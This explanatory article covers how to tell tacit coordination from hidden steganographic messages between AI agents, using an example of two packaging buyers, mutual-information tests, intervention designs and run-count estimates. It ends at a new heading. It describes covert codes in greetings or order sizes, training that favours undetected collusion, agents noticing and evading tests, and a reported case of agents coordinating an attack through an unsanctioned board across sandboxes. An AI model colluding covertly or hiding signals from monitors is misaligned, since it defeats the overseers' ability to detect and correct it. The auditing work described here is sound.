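# Tacit Coordination and Hidden Messages Among AI Agents: How to Tell Them Apart

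## What is the difference between coordinating without a message and hiding one?

AI agents can act in concert without anyone having arranged it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) defines an agent as a language model run in a software loop, in which it plans a step, acts through its available tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Firms already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and these agents increasingly deal with those of other firms. When agents' choices match, there are two broad explanations. One is tacit coordination, in which no message passes between the agents and they reach the same choice separately because they read the situation alike or follow the same rule. The other is a hidden message, which one agent passes to another through text or actions that look ordinary to an observer, a practice known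 as steganography. Someone who sees only the matching choices cannot tell which happened.

### Two buyers and four suppliers

Suppose two unrelated firms each have an agent buy their packaging. Every Monday, each agent orders from one of the same four suppliers, A, B, C or D, through an online marketplace. The supplier changes from week to week, but for ten weeks in a row both agents choose the same one.

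In one version of the story, the agents have never exchanged a message. Both see the marketplace's posted prices and delivery times, and both run on the same model with similar instructions. They therefore share a policy, a rule for choosing an action in a given situation, which here is to pick the cheapest supplier that can deliver by Friday. In some weeks two suppliers tie. If both firms get a bulk discount when they order from the same supplier, each agent has a reason to guess how the other will break the tie, and each picks the one listed higher in the marketplace. That supplier is a focal point, an option that stands out to all parties, so each expects the others to choose it.

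In the other version, the first agent has private information, which the second agent has not received and cannot infer from anything both agents see. Every Monday a broker tells the first agent, in confidence, which of four suppliers will cut its price by the evening. The two firms share a loading bay, so the first agent also sends the second a routine note about lorry times. The note is a channel, a route by which one agent can affect what another observes. It can open with any of four equally ordinary greetings, and both agents take each greeting to stand for a different supplier. This shared rule for reading a signal is a convention. A manager who checks the note finds lorry times and nothing odd, but the choice of greeting carries two bits of information, which is enough to identify one of four suppliers.

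The record of orders could be identical in both versions. Ten matches in a row would rule out random choice, but they wouldn't show that a message was sent. Two agents that chose at random would match one week in four, so ten matches in a row would have a chance of about one in a million. But suppose each agent independently follows the same rule nine weeks in ten and otherwise picks one of the other three suppliers at random. The chance of a match in any week is then 0.9² + 3 × (1/30)², or about 0.81, and ten in a row will happen about one time in eight. The two versions differ in what the second agent's order depends on, which is public prices in one and the first agent's secret in the other. An experiment can vary either of these while holding the other fixed.

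### Schelling's meeting place and Simmons's warden

Tacit coordination and hidden messages are both older than language models. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described two people who must meet in New York City on a given day. They have not been told where, have no prior understanding, and cannot communicate, and each knows that the other is in the same position. When Schelling put the problem to a small, informal sample of people, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. People choose the booth because they expect the other person to choose it and to expect the same of them, even though it is no better a place to meet than a library or a bar.

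An option stands out more easily when it is the only one of its kind. One of Schelling's test maps showed a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house would all have met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

Standard game theory doesn't explain this success. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 win. Every winning pair is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one winning pair to another. Yet people tend to converge on 1, 50 or 100. To account for this, the paper adds a salience function *S*, which gives each equilibrium *e* a score of zero or more,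 and defines the focal point as the equilibrium with the highest *S(e)*. Two players who each choose a focal point can still fail to match unless their scores already rank the same option highest and they break ties in the same way.

Grand Central was the most common answer because of local habit. In the interview *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005), Schelling explained that many of the people in the sample were students at a time when most New England colleges admitted only men or only women. Couples took the train to New York and met at the station's information desk. Students who were asked the question decades later almost never answered Grand Central. An auditor from outside a group can therefore miss a focal point that is obvious to everyone inside it, and may suspect a hidden message where there was none.

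Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed the other half of the problem, hiding a message, in 1984. Two accomplices sit in widely separated cells and can write to each other only through messengers who work for the warden. The warden allows the letters in the hope of slipping in a forged one, on condition that their contents are completely open to inspection. The prisoners accept because they need to plan an escape, but they insist on authentication, a way to check that a letter really comes from the partner. They then have to communicate secretly through letters the warden can read.

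The prisoners can hide a message in the bits that authenticate their letters. Simmons restates this result in a follow-up paper, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. If a letter carries *r* bits of authentication, the prisoners can use *l* of them, where *l* is less than *r*, for a secret message. The open text stays the same, but protection against forgery falls from *r* bits to *r − l*. Under quite reasonable conditions, even discovering that the secret channel exists can be as hard as breaking the underlying cryptography.

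Schelling's two strangers can meet at Grand Central without communicating, because the situation they share gives them all they need to settle on the same focal point. Simmons's prisoners need their channel because one of them has a plan that the other cannot guess. For example, a prisoner cannot work out which night the partner has picked for the escape unless that night is the obvious one.

### Five routes to the same choice

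AI agents can make matching choices in more ways than either story includes. If both buyers order from supplier C, for example, they could have reached that choice in at least five ways.

| Route | How both agents come to order from C | Does a message pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Common inputs or a common policy | Both see the same prices and apply the same rule | No |
| Reasoning about salience | Several suppliers tie, and each agent picks the one that it expects the other to find obvious | No |
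| Reaction to visible conduct | The second agent sees in the marketplace's public record that the first chose C last week, and follows | No, unless a convention gives the order a further meaning |
| Hidden message | The opening of the lorry note stands for C | Yes, in disguise |
| Open but unauthorised message | The first agent names C in plain words, over a channel that the firms never approved | Yes, undisguised |

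The first route doesn't require either agent to know that the other exists, whereas salience reasoning involves thinking about the other agent. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart when both agents run on related models. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family match more often than mixed groups do, and they attributed this to less varied output.

The line between message and no message is least clear in visible conduct. Economists commonly call collusion explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that this distinction may break down for agents that can communicate in ways very different from human speech. Reid and colleagues note that the size and timing of bids could carry a signal. In the supplier example, the second agent may copy last week's order simply because the first agent's choice is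 evidence of a good deal, which makes the copying a reaction. If the first agent orders 101 boxes instead of 100, and both agents take the odd box to mean "switch to D next week", the order contains a hidden message, even though neither agent has written anything. The order is a message only because the agents share that convention, and the public record does not show whether they do.

Agents sometimes coordinate through messages they don't disguise. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned shared message board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents used the board within a single week, although each was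 in a separate sandbox meant to isolate it from the others. An overseer who knew about the board could have read the messages. Oversight failed for lack of access and attention, which is a different problem from decoding an innocent-looking note.

Tacit coordination can also help agents hide messages. The sender and receiver of a hidden message have to settle on a set of possible secrets, a way of encoding them and a way of decoding them. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) points out that they need not discuss these beforehand, so there may be no such discussion for an overseer to catch. If one choice of each stands out to both agents, they can settle on it without any exchange, just as Schelling's pair settled on the station. They can then use the code to send information that tacit coordination alone could not convey.

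In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that shared salience can also determine which secret is worth sending. If both buyers already regard "is supplier A about to fail?" as the one question that matters, the first agent can send a single bit, yes or no, instead of describing A's accounts. Limiting how much information can leak then doesn't limit the damage. This is a theoretical argument about the worst case, and it requires a simple, high-stakes fact that both agents pick out as the important one. Schroeder de Witt accepts that narrowing the channel still protects against harms that would require sending many details.

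### Harm is a separate question

None of the five routes is wrongful in itself. Collusion here means coordination by some agents against the aims of the system's operator or at the expense of others, with or without a message. Aharon and colleagues describe a search-and-rescue team in which human commanders, drones and software planners all converge on a missing person's last known location, which is what everyone wants. Two selling agents also coordinate without a message when each learns, from watching the other's prices, that undercutting is unprofitable, but their customers then pay higher prices.

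Focal points can lead to bad outcomes as well as good ones. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. If both are friendly, each gets 50. If both are aggressive, each gets 20. If only one is friendly, that player gets nothing and the aggressive one gets 40. Both matching outcomes are equilibria. On an island where everyone expects aggression, a person who is the only one to try friendliness drops from 20 to 0, so the bad outcome persists without any conspiracy, even though everyone would prefer the other.

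Hidden messages can also be harmless. The first buyer's coded greeting might warn the second that C's boxes fall apart in the rain. Both firms would be glad of the result, and only C would lose by it. The firms would still have reason to worry about a channel they couldn't read, because the same greeting could carry a confidential quote the following week. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, therefore presents a test for private codes as evidence that agents are using a private channel, not as proof of collusion.

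Motwani and colleagues show that agents can also learn to collude secretly without any wish to deceive, because an ordinary objective with a penalty can favour secrecy. Suppose an agent's objective is *J = g + h*, where *g* measures success at the main goal (cheap packaging) and *h* measures compliance with the conditions on reaching it (no sharing of confidential quotes). Suppose also that open and secret collusion raise *g* equally, and that collusion lowers *h* only if it is caught. Secret collusion then scores higher than honest conduct because it raises *g* without lowering *h*, and higher than open collusion because it avoids the penalty. Training that rewards *J* will therefore favour secret collusion if the agents are capable of it. This assumes that secret collusion is never caught, and a real chance of detection would shrink or reverse its advantage.

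How the agents coordinate still matters, because it determines which remedies can work. Changing the messages cannot stop coordination that doesn't depend on them. If the firms have every lorry note reworded before delivery, they will destroy a code hidden in the greeting. But if the agents match because they share a policy, the rewording will leave every order unchanged, and the firms may believe that they have dealt with the problem. Reid and colleagues separate explicit, tacit and steganographic collusion for this reason, and observe that monitoring which relies on seeing an exchange fails when there is no detectable exchange. Denamganaï applies the same distinction to detectors, noting that a monitor that reads messages can catch an open agreement and the receiver's behaviour can reveal a private code, but neither kind of evidence exists when shared incentives alone align the agents and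 their messages stay neutral. Conversely, moving one buyer to a different model may break up a shared policy, but it will not stop two different models from using a convention that both have learned.

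## What experiment would show that a message was used?

An experimenter who controls the broker's secret tip can tell the two versions of the supplier story apart by changing only the tip and seeing whether the second agent orders from a different supplier.

### Changing the secret

The informed agent is the one that hears the broker's tip, and the other agent is its partner. In what follows, italic letters are variables, not suppliers. *X* is the informed agent's private information, in this case which supplier will cut its price. *B* is the partner's action, in this case its order. *C* is everything the two agents share, including the posted prices, the delivery times and any instructions and training they have in common.

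Suppose that no information about *X* reaches the partner. It then chooses on the basis of *C*, perhaps with some randomness of its own. Two runs with the same *C* and different tips put it in exactly the same position, so it orders from each supplier with the same probability in both. In symbols, *P(B | X, C) = P(B | C)*, which is the same as

*I(X; B | C) = 0.*

The quantity *I* is mutual information, the average amount, in bits, by which learning the tip reduces uncertainty about the order when *C* is already known. If the partner is equally likely to order from any of four suppliers, an observer starts with two bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is two bits if the tip always reveals the order, one bit if it narrows the order to two equally likely suppliers, and zero if it leaves the odds unchanged. Mathematically, mutual information is the average of log₂[*P(x, b | c)* / (*P(x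 | c) P(b | c)*)] over all combinations of tip, order and shared circumstances. The fraction compares how often a tip and an order occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated under those circumstances.

If the tip is random, *C* stays fixed, and the partner's orders still shift with the tip, then information about the tip must have reached the partner. An experimenter can conclude this without finding or decoding a message. The conclusion follows from the definitions and is not an empirical finding. It also doesn't identify the route. The information could have travelled in a coded greeting, in plain words over an unapproved channel, or in an order that the partner could see.

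The experimenter has to give at least one agent relevant information that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that if the agents' private evidence adds no information about the right answer beyond what they all share, exchanging messages cannot add any either, because a message can contain only what its sender knew, plus noise. Discussion may still help by letting a model do more computation on the same facts, but a benchmark in which every agent reads the same prompt cannot show that one agent informed another.

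### Four suppliers and two bits

Suppose each of the four suppliers is equally likely to be the one that cuts its price. If the firms only want both agents to order from the same supplier, the agents don't need a message, because they can both pick the supplier at the top of the list and match every week.

Suppose the firms want both agents to order from the supplier named in the tip. Whatever rule the partner follows, its choice is independent of the tip. If it picks the four suppliers with probabilities *q₁* to *q₄*, its chance of being right is ¼*q₁* + ¼*q₂* + ¼*q₃* + ¼*q₄*, which is always ¼. A lottery that both agents can watch doesn't help, because it is also independent of the tip. The two agents cannot both be right more often than the partner is, so the chance that both are right is at most ¼.

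A one-bit message can take two values. The partner can match each value to one supplier, so it is right for two of the four possible tips. A two-bit message can take four values, enough for all four tips.

| What reaches the partner | Best rate of ordering from the same supplier | Best rate of both ordering from the favoured supplier |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 100% | 25% |
| One bit | 100% | 50% |
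| Two bits | 100% | 100% |

These rates are calculated for this example, and they show that an auditor should track how often the partner orders from the supplier named in a random, secret tip. A shared policy can produce a long run of matches, but it cannot make the partner more likely to choose the named supplier unless a public clue reveals the tip.

### Correlated choices from a common source

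An agent's private information can predict its partner's action even when the two have exchanged nothing. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the idea that players might base their choices on related private signals from an outside source. If no player can gain by unilaterally departing from the plan, the arrangement is now called a correlated equilibrium.

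Forges and Ray (2024) retell one of Aumann's examples. A device picks output 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The row player learns only whether the output was 1, and the column player learns only whether it was 3. The row player plays "bottom" if it was 1 and "top" otherwise. The column player plays "right" if it was 3 and "left" otherwise. Outputs 1, 2 and 3 give payoffs of (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7), so each player averages 5. Without the device, the best Nash equilibrium gives each player 14/3, about 4.67.

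Each player does best to follow the plan. If the row player hears that the output was not 1, the column player is equally likely to play left or right, so "top" yields (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average. The other two options, "bottom" and "middle", yield averages of 3.5 and 1.5.

The players exchange no messages, but their signals are related. When the device outputs 1, the column player always plays left; otherwise, left and right are equally likely. By the formula above, the row player's signal therefore carries about 0.25 bits of information about the column player's action. An auditor who took that signal as *X* and overlooked the device would wrongly conclude that the players had communicated.

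Two buying agents could be in the same position if their firms subscribed to the same market forecast and each received a different part of it. One way to avoid the mistake is to count the forecast as part of *C*, even though neither agent sees all of it. A safer way is to draw the informed agent's tip at random and leave the partner's inputs unchanged. The tip then doesn't come from the forecast, so related forecasts can't connect it with the partner's order.

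### Signals that nobody used

Researchers faced a version of this problem before language-model agents were common, when they trained small neural networks to invent their own signals. In most papers, they treated a rise in reward after adding a channel as evidence of communication. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, argued for finer measures. They distinguished positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes the receiving agent's behaviour.

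The main experiment by Lowe and colleagues produced signalling with almost no listening. Two agents learned by trial and reward to play simple games whose payoffs changed every round, and could send each other symbols before acting. In games with two options, an agent's messages predicted its own next action, with mutual information of 0.202. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random symbol before delivery. The original messages predicted their senders' actions about as well, at 0.198, although no other agent ever received them.

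The correlation arose because each network computed its message and its action from the same internal layers. When Lowe and colleagues gave messages a separate network, the figure dropped to 0.028. The agents also had little reason to use the messages, since both could see both players' payoffs. A classifier predicted the other player's move about as well without the message as with it, so *C* already contained nearly everything that the message could have added.

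Lowe and colleagues measured listening directly with the causal influence of communication. The experimenter holds one game fixed, feeds the receiver each possible message in turn, and computes the mutual information between message and action. In 89% of the two-option games and 99.9% of the eight-option games, the result was within 2% of the value it takes when messages make no difference.

The experiment should hold the game fixed. Suppose a receiver always makes the best reply to an honest announcement. The best reply to "I will play 1" is option 1 in some games and option 2 in others, depending on the payoffs. An auditor who pools all the games will find no relation between messages and replies, even though the receiver uses every message.

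In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) developed a related measure and used it as a reward. For each action an agent took, they calculated how the other agent's next move would have changed if the first had acted differently. On average, this equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, given the state of the game. They had to hold fixed both what the other agent could see and its internal memory, because otherwise earlier events could link the two actions and be mistaken for influence.

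Under the 2019 definition, an agent listens if even one message changes its behaviour at all. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this a relatively weak requirement and adds a graded version that measures sensitivity. For an auditor, an agent that reacts only to an alarming message is very different from one that can tell four greetings apart.

### Five interventions

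The table lists several experiments that follow from the criterion, with the result each explanation predicts for the two buyers. A "hit" means that the partner orders from the supplier named in the real tip. The predictions follow from the definitions and assume that the partner cannot see the informed agent's order before placing its own.

| Intervention | Shared policy | Focal point | Hidden message |
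|---|---|---|---|
| Change the informed agent's tip | Partner's orders stay the same | Partner's orders stay the same | Partner's orders follow the new tip |
| Deliver notes from an unrelated run | Orders stay the same | Orders stay the same | Orders follow the other run's tip, and hits fall to 25% |
| Remove the notes | Orders stay the same | Orders stay the same | Hits fall to 25% |
| Make a different supplier stand out to both agents | No change, unless the shared rule uses that cue | Both agents move to the new standout | Orders still follow the tip |
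| Replace the partner with a different model | Matches fall, unless the newcomer follows the same rule | Matches continue if the newcomer finds the same supplier obvious | Hits fall to 25%, unless the newcomer knows the convention |

**Changing the tip**, a fact that only the sender has, gives the most direct evidence that the receiver used the message. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on diffusion language models, which produce an answer by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. The researchers trained an adapter that compresses one agent's internal state into four numerical vectors and passes them to another agent. They then changed the sender's fact and kept the receiver's own input the same. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it chose the answer that fitted the new fact. Because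 the researchers built and trained this channel themselves, the experiment shows that the test can detect a message that no human can read, but not that agents set up such channels unprompted.

**Swapping messages** between runs is easier when the experimenter can intercept notes but not plant tips. Gazzaev and colleagues found that, on the same task, the receiver was right 72.9% of the time with the matching message, 9.3% with a message from another example and 8.6% with none. They also gave two agents school science questions with eight options, and each agent had one of the two facts needed for the answer. The receiver scored 80.8% with matching messages, 46.8% with swapped ones and 72.6% with none.

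The 34-point gap between matching and swapped messages shows that the receiver used their content. Much of that gap arose because the wrong message was much worse than silence on these questions. Matching messages helped the receiver by only 8.2 points compared with silence. An auditor who used the 34-point gap to measure how much two colluding agents gained would overstate the gain about fourfold.

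A changed answer doesn't prove that an agent used a message, because irrelevant changes to a prompt can also change a language model's answer. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) reports a control in which messages written for a different question changed between 4% and 30% of agents' answers, depending on the set-up. Rotating the order of the answer options, with no message at all, changed between 7% and 75%. Reruns without any change reproduced every answer, so random variation was not the cause. An auditor therefore has to check which supplier gets the order. If the partner receives a note from a run in which supplier D was favoured, an order placed with D is evidence of a code, whereas a switch to another supplier may only mean that the unfamiliar text disrupted the partner's choice.

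A small average effect can also hide two larger effects that offset each other. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studied agents that exchange internal states instead of text, and compared the real message with no message and with a message from another example. With a small model, Qwen3-4B, on school arithmetic problems, the real message lowered accuracy by 1.00 percentage point compared with no message. A message from another example lowered it by 6.17 points, so the right content raised accuracy by 5.17 points relative to the wrong content. An auditor who compared only the real message with no message would have concluded that the message had almost no effect.

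Zhang and Emu also had the receiver generate a message for itself with the same amount of computation. On the arithmetic problems, the receiver's own message did slightly better than the sender's, though the difference was within the margin of error. The receiver used content specific to the problem, but there was no clear sign that it needed another agent to supply that content. The supplier test removes this doubt because its tip is random, so the partner cannot work it out alone however long it thinks.

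A receiver may respond to what an ordinary-language message contains or to whom it seems to come from. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) let four open models exchange one-sentence messages before each round of a repeated two-player game. Averaged over all set-ups, the agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. To find out why, the researchers replayed decisions with the history fixed and varied only the message. The versions included the partner's real message, the agent's own text attributed to the partner, unrelated text with and without the partner's name, and no message. Comparing the partner's real message with unrelated text under the partner's name isolates the effect of content, and adding or removing the name isolates the effect of attribution.

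The obvious experiment, removing the channel, can mislead in both directions. As Lowe and colleagues point out, neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so an agent may fail when messages stop arriving even if they contained nothing useful. It may also do just as well without them because it has learned another way to coordinate. They recommend training one set of agents with the channel and another without it. That is rarely practical for agents built on a commercial language model, so it helps to add a third condition with a neutral message. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) describes such a design for bidding markets where agents privately share internal states. It compares otherwise identical interactions in which the private message arrives, a neutral one replaces it, or nothing arrives. If performance collapses only when nothing arrives, the missing input is a more likely cause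 than the lost information.

A placebo can also cast doubt on an apparent benefit of discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a debate in which each agent held a different part of the evidence. The debate did worse than a version whose messages had mismatched content, and worse than guessing among the four options. It did beat a pool of agents that answered independently and used fewer resources, but that doesn't show that the debating agents combined what they knew.

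**Altering the cues** is the only intervention in the table with a distinctive predicted result for focal points. The experimenter might show both agents a list with a different supplier at the top or in bold. Agents that rely on salience should both switch to that supplier, while agents that use the tip should keep their original choice.

Removing focal points altogether is harder. Even equivalent options, like the numbers in the game that Aharon and colleagues describe, differ in name or position. If an experimenter renames the suppliers K, M, Q and T to make them neutral, K becomes a new focal point because it comes first alphabetically. The large effect of rotating answer options in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* suggests that list position matters too. The experimenter can instead give each agent its own random names and order for the suppliers. If nothing else distinguishes the suppliers,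 the agents should then match only one time in four. But private relabelling also breaks any code that refers to a name or list position, so a fall in matches doesn't show whether the agents were relying on focal points or a code. Changing the cue for both agents in the same way avoids that ambiguity.

**Replacing the partner** is the weakest of the five when used alone. A newcomer from a different model family may lack both the old partner's policy and its convention, and lacking either would reduce the number of matches. The test is more informative if the experimenter also changes the tip and compares how closely each receiver's orders follow it, which is the idea behind the steganographic gap. Schroeder de Witt notes that an overseer cannot pose as a partner once agents authenticate their messages, because the informed agent can recognise the impostor and say nothing of interest.

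### Where the test can go wrong

If both buyers read from a shared file that dates from before the broker's tip, the file is part of *C*, and both runs should start from the same copy. If the informed agent can write to the file after the tip, the file is a channel, and removing only the lorry notes does not cut the agents off from each other. A tip from last week may also remain in the partner's own memory and affect this week's order. Restoring the same saved state before every run removes that effect.

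The result is also harder to interpret when agents can see each other's actions. Suppose the partner can see the informed agent's order before placing its own. Changing the tip changes the first order, and the partner may copy that order in the hope of a bargain. *I(X; B | C)* is then correctly above zero, because information about the tip has reached the partner, but the criterion does not distinguish a reaction from a hidden message. The distinction can be hard to draw, as in one game studied by Jaques and colleagues. An agent rewarded for influencing others learned to move only when it was going after an apple and to stand still otherwise. Another agent, which could not see the apple, treated the movement as a sign that there was one. The researchers described this as a binary code, though the game had no message channel.

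To test whether the first order carried the information, the experimenter can hide it until the partner has chosen, or replay the same recorded order while changing the tip. If the partner still follows the tip, the information came by another route. If it stops, the order carried the information, and a forced deviation can help to show how the partner responds to it. It also helps to vary small details separately. If a partner changes supplier when an order goes from 100 boxes to 101, the switch is hard to explain as a search for a better price.

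Agents may also notice the test. An informed agent that recognises a planted tip can keep it to itself, and a partner that recognises a swapped note can ignore it. This weakens a negative result much more than a positive one. If a random tip changes the partner's orders, information got through whatever the agents suspected, but if the orders don't change, the agents may have behaved differently because they were being observed. Realistic substitutes make the test harder to spot. Zhang and Emu used real messages of similar length from other examples for their main comparisons and kept noise and scrambled text for diagnostic checks.

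When agents send messages in both directions, a test of only the final message can miss the earlier request that made it useful. In another of Gazzaev and colleagues' tasks, one agent knew which of ten entries it needed from a table, but the other agent had the table. The first had to request the entry before the second could send it. The agents succeeded every time with two exchanges, but only 10.8% of the time with a single late one.

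With more than two agents, testing one pair at a time may reveal nothing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates this with three independent random bits and a target that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The three bits together determine the target, but knowing only one or two of them doesn't help predict it. A group's actions could depend on its members' secrets in the same way. To detect this, the experimenter has to change one secret while holding the others fixed. In the example, changing one bit this way flips the target every time. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) applies a related idea to groups of three agents. It measures how much the three together reveal about the group's future result and subtracts what the most informative pair reveals.

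All of this assumes that somebody can set the tip. An auditor who watches agents from several firms usually cannot, and has only their visible behaviour to work with. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, frames detection in that setting as a hypothesis test. The proposed detector measures mutual information between an agent's visible output and a result such as who wins an auction, on the premise that there will be almost none if the agents are not colluding. The experiment has not been run yet. But two honest agents that react to the same prices will also show mutual information, because their outputs and the result both depend on *C*. Comparing suspected agents with agents known to be honest helps only if the honest agents face the same prices and are as similar to each other as the suspected ones are.

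### How many runs are enough?

Detecting a weak signal takes a large experiment. Suppose the informed agent's code is unreliable, so the partner orders from the favoured supplier 35% of the time instead of the 25% expected by chance. If the partner's remaining orders are spread evenly over the other three suppliers, each order carries about 0.036 bits of information about the tip.

Suppose also that the experimenter compares two arms, one with the real notes and one with notes from unrelated runs. A standard approximation for the number of runs in each arm is

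*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will raise a false alarm one time in twenty if there is no difference. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p₁* = 0.25 and *p₂* = 0.35, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 325 runs per arm.

| Hit rate with the real notes, against 25% with unrelated notes | Runs needed per arm |
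|---|---|
| 50%, as with a reliable one-bit code | about 55 |
| 35% | about 325 |
| 30% | about 1,250 |

Testing only whether information got through takes fewer runs. If the tip is random and equally likely to name each supplier, the hit rate without a message is exactly 25% by design, so it needn't be estimated. A single arm of about 156 runs can then detect a hit rate of 35%. The arm with unrelated notes is still needed to show that the information came through the notes rather than by some other route.

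Signals that agents use only occasionally take many runs to detect, even if they are perfectly clear. In the games that Jaques and colleagues studied, an agent's influence through messages exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of time steps, because listeners responded only when it was useful. If the buyers used a flawless two-bit code one week in ten and otherwise ignored the tip, the hit rate would be 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 100%, or 32.5%. Detecting that would take about 570 runs per arm. If the auditor can guess when a secret would be most valuable, it makes sense to concentrate the tests then.

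The formula also assumes the runs are independent. Fifty weeks of orders from one pair of agents don't count as fifty independent runs, because the agents remember earlier weeks and may settle into a habit. Lorè and colleagues dealt with this by treating each ten-round game as one unit when calculating their margins of error. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* compares its measurements with those from shuffled versions of the same data. As a check, it also shuffles the data in short blocks, which preserves some of the continuity within each block.

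A test that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small. To conclude that a channel is practically harmless, an auditor has to decide in advance how small an effect would be negligible, then show that the whole margin of error lies within that range. Zhang and Emu set their limit at one percentage point in either direction. None of the effects they plotted for the arithmetic and competition-mathematics problems met this standard, even those not clearly different from zero.

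## How well do language models coordinate when they cannot communicate?

An auditor who sees two agents make the same choice needs to know how often they would match without a message. Language models don't choose at random. Copies of one model match far more often than people do. Models from different companies also match more often than people do, but by a smaller margin.

### Measuring agreement

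Researchers usually measure this with the coordination index, the probability that two agents drawn at random from a group made the same choice. If *n* agents choose and *m* of them choose a given option, the index is

*CI* = Σ *m*(*m* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose ten agents each order from one of the four suppliers, and seven choose A, two choose B and one chooses C. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to draw a first and a second agent. In 7 × 6 = 42 of them both agents chose A, and in 2 × 1 = 2 both chose B. The index is 44/90, or about 0.49. Subtracting 1 from each count stops the formula from pairing an agent with itself.

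Agents choosing at random agree more often when there are fewer options, so an index of 0.49 means more with a hundred options than with two. Aharon and colleagues therefore also multiply the index by the number of options. Random choice then scores about 1 on any question, and perfect agreement scores the number of options. The ten buyers had four options, so they score 4 × 0.49, or about 1.96, which means they agree roughly twice as often as they would by chance.

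### Agreement with and without a reward for it

A high index doesn't show whether the agents were trying to match. To test this, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave 16 language models three versions of the same 12 open questions, each asking for one answer of a given kind, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. The first version asked for any valid answer. The second promised a reward only if another model gave the same answer, and the third only if the other model gave a different one. They ran every version of every question 50 times on each model, with no memory between runs. They also recruited 301 people in the United States, assigned each person to one version, and offered a $1 bonus in place of the models' imaginary reward.

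| Who is paired | Agreement with no reward for it | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 3.5% |

Ballestero and colleagues call the agreement in the first column primary monoculture, meaning similarity that exists before anyone has a reason to match. They call the adjustment in the other two columns strategic monoculture. Rewarding matches raised agreement by 14 percentage points among copies, 16 among different models and 17 among people. Models therefore owe most of their lead over people to their existing similarity and little to greater skill at anticipating a partner. Copies did have less room to improve, since some already agreed almost every time.

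Individual models show the difference between a shared policy and focal reasoning more clearly than the averages do. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 92% of the time with no reward, 92% when told to match and 93% when told to differ. They gave much the same answers whatever the instruction, so they shared a policy but showed no sign of reasoning about a partner. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61% of the time with no reward, 85% when told to match and 12% when told to differ. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agreed less often when told to match, dropping from 89% to 79%.

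The average rise of 14 points also understates how much the models changed their answers. They chose the number 1 in 5.8% of answers when any positive number would do, and in 78.8% when they had to match a partner. They gave up numbers they would otherwise have favoured for one they expected a partner to choose, as focal reasoning predicts. Two copies of a model that reason this way are still following the same rule, so their matches alone cannot separate focal reasoning from a shared policy. The mixed pairs help distinguish the two, because models with different training also moved towards each other.

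Models' written explanations of their reasoning are weaker evidence. In a typical example from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentions Schelling points and chooses the option called Alpha because it comes first in the alphabet and in the description. Ballestero and colleagues had another model classify thousands of such explanations. The share that reasoned about what a partner would find salient was 68 points higher in the matching version than in the version with no reward. Agreement was only 14 points higher. Much of the agreement would have occurred without that reasoning.

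Telling a model who its partner was made little difference. When the instructions described the partner as an identical copy, agreement rose by 1.7 points in the matching version and fell by 2.0 points in the differing version, but neither change was statistically significant. Describing the partner as a person had no detectable effect either. Temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output, mattered more. Agreement rose in all three versions at the lowest temperature and fell, though not significantly, at the highest. Even at the highest setting, models remained better than people at matching and worse at differing.

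### What stands out to a model

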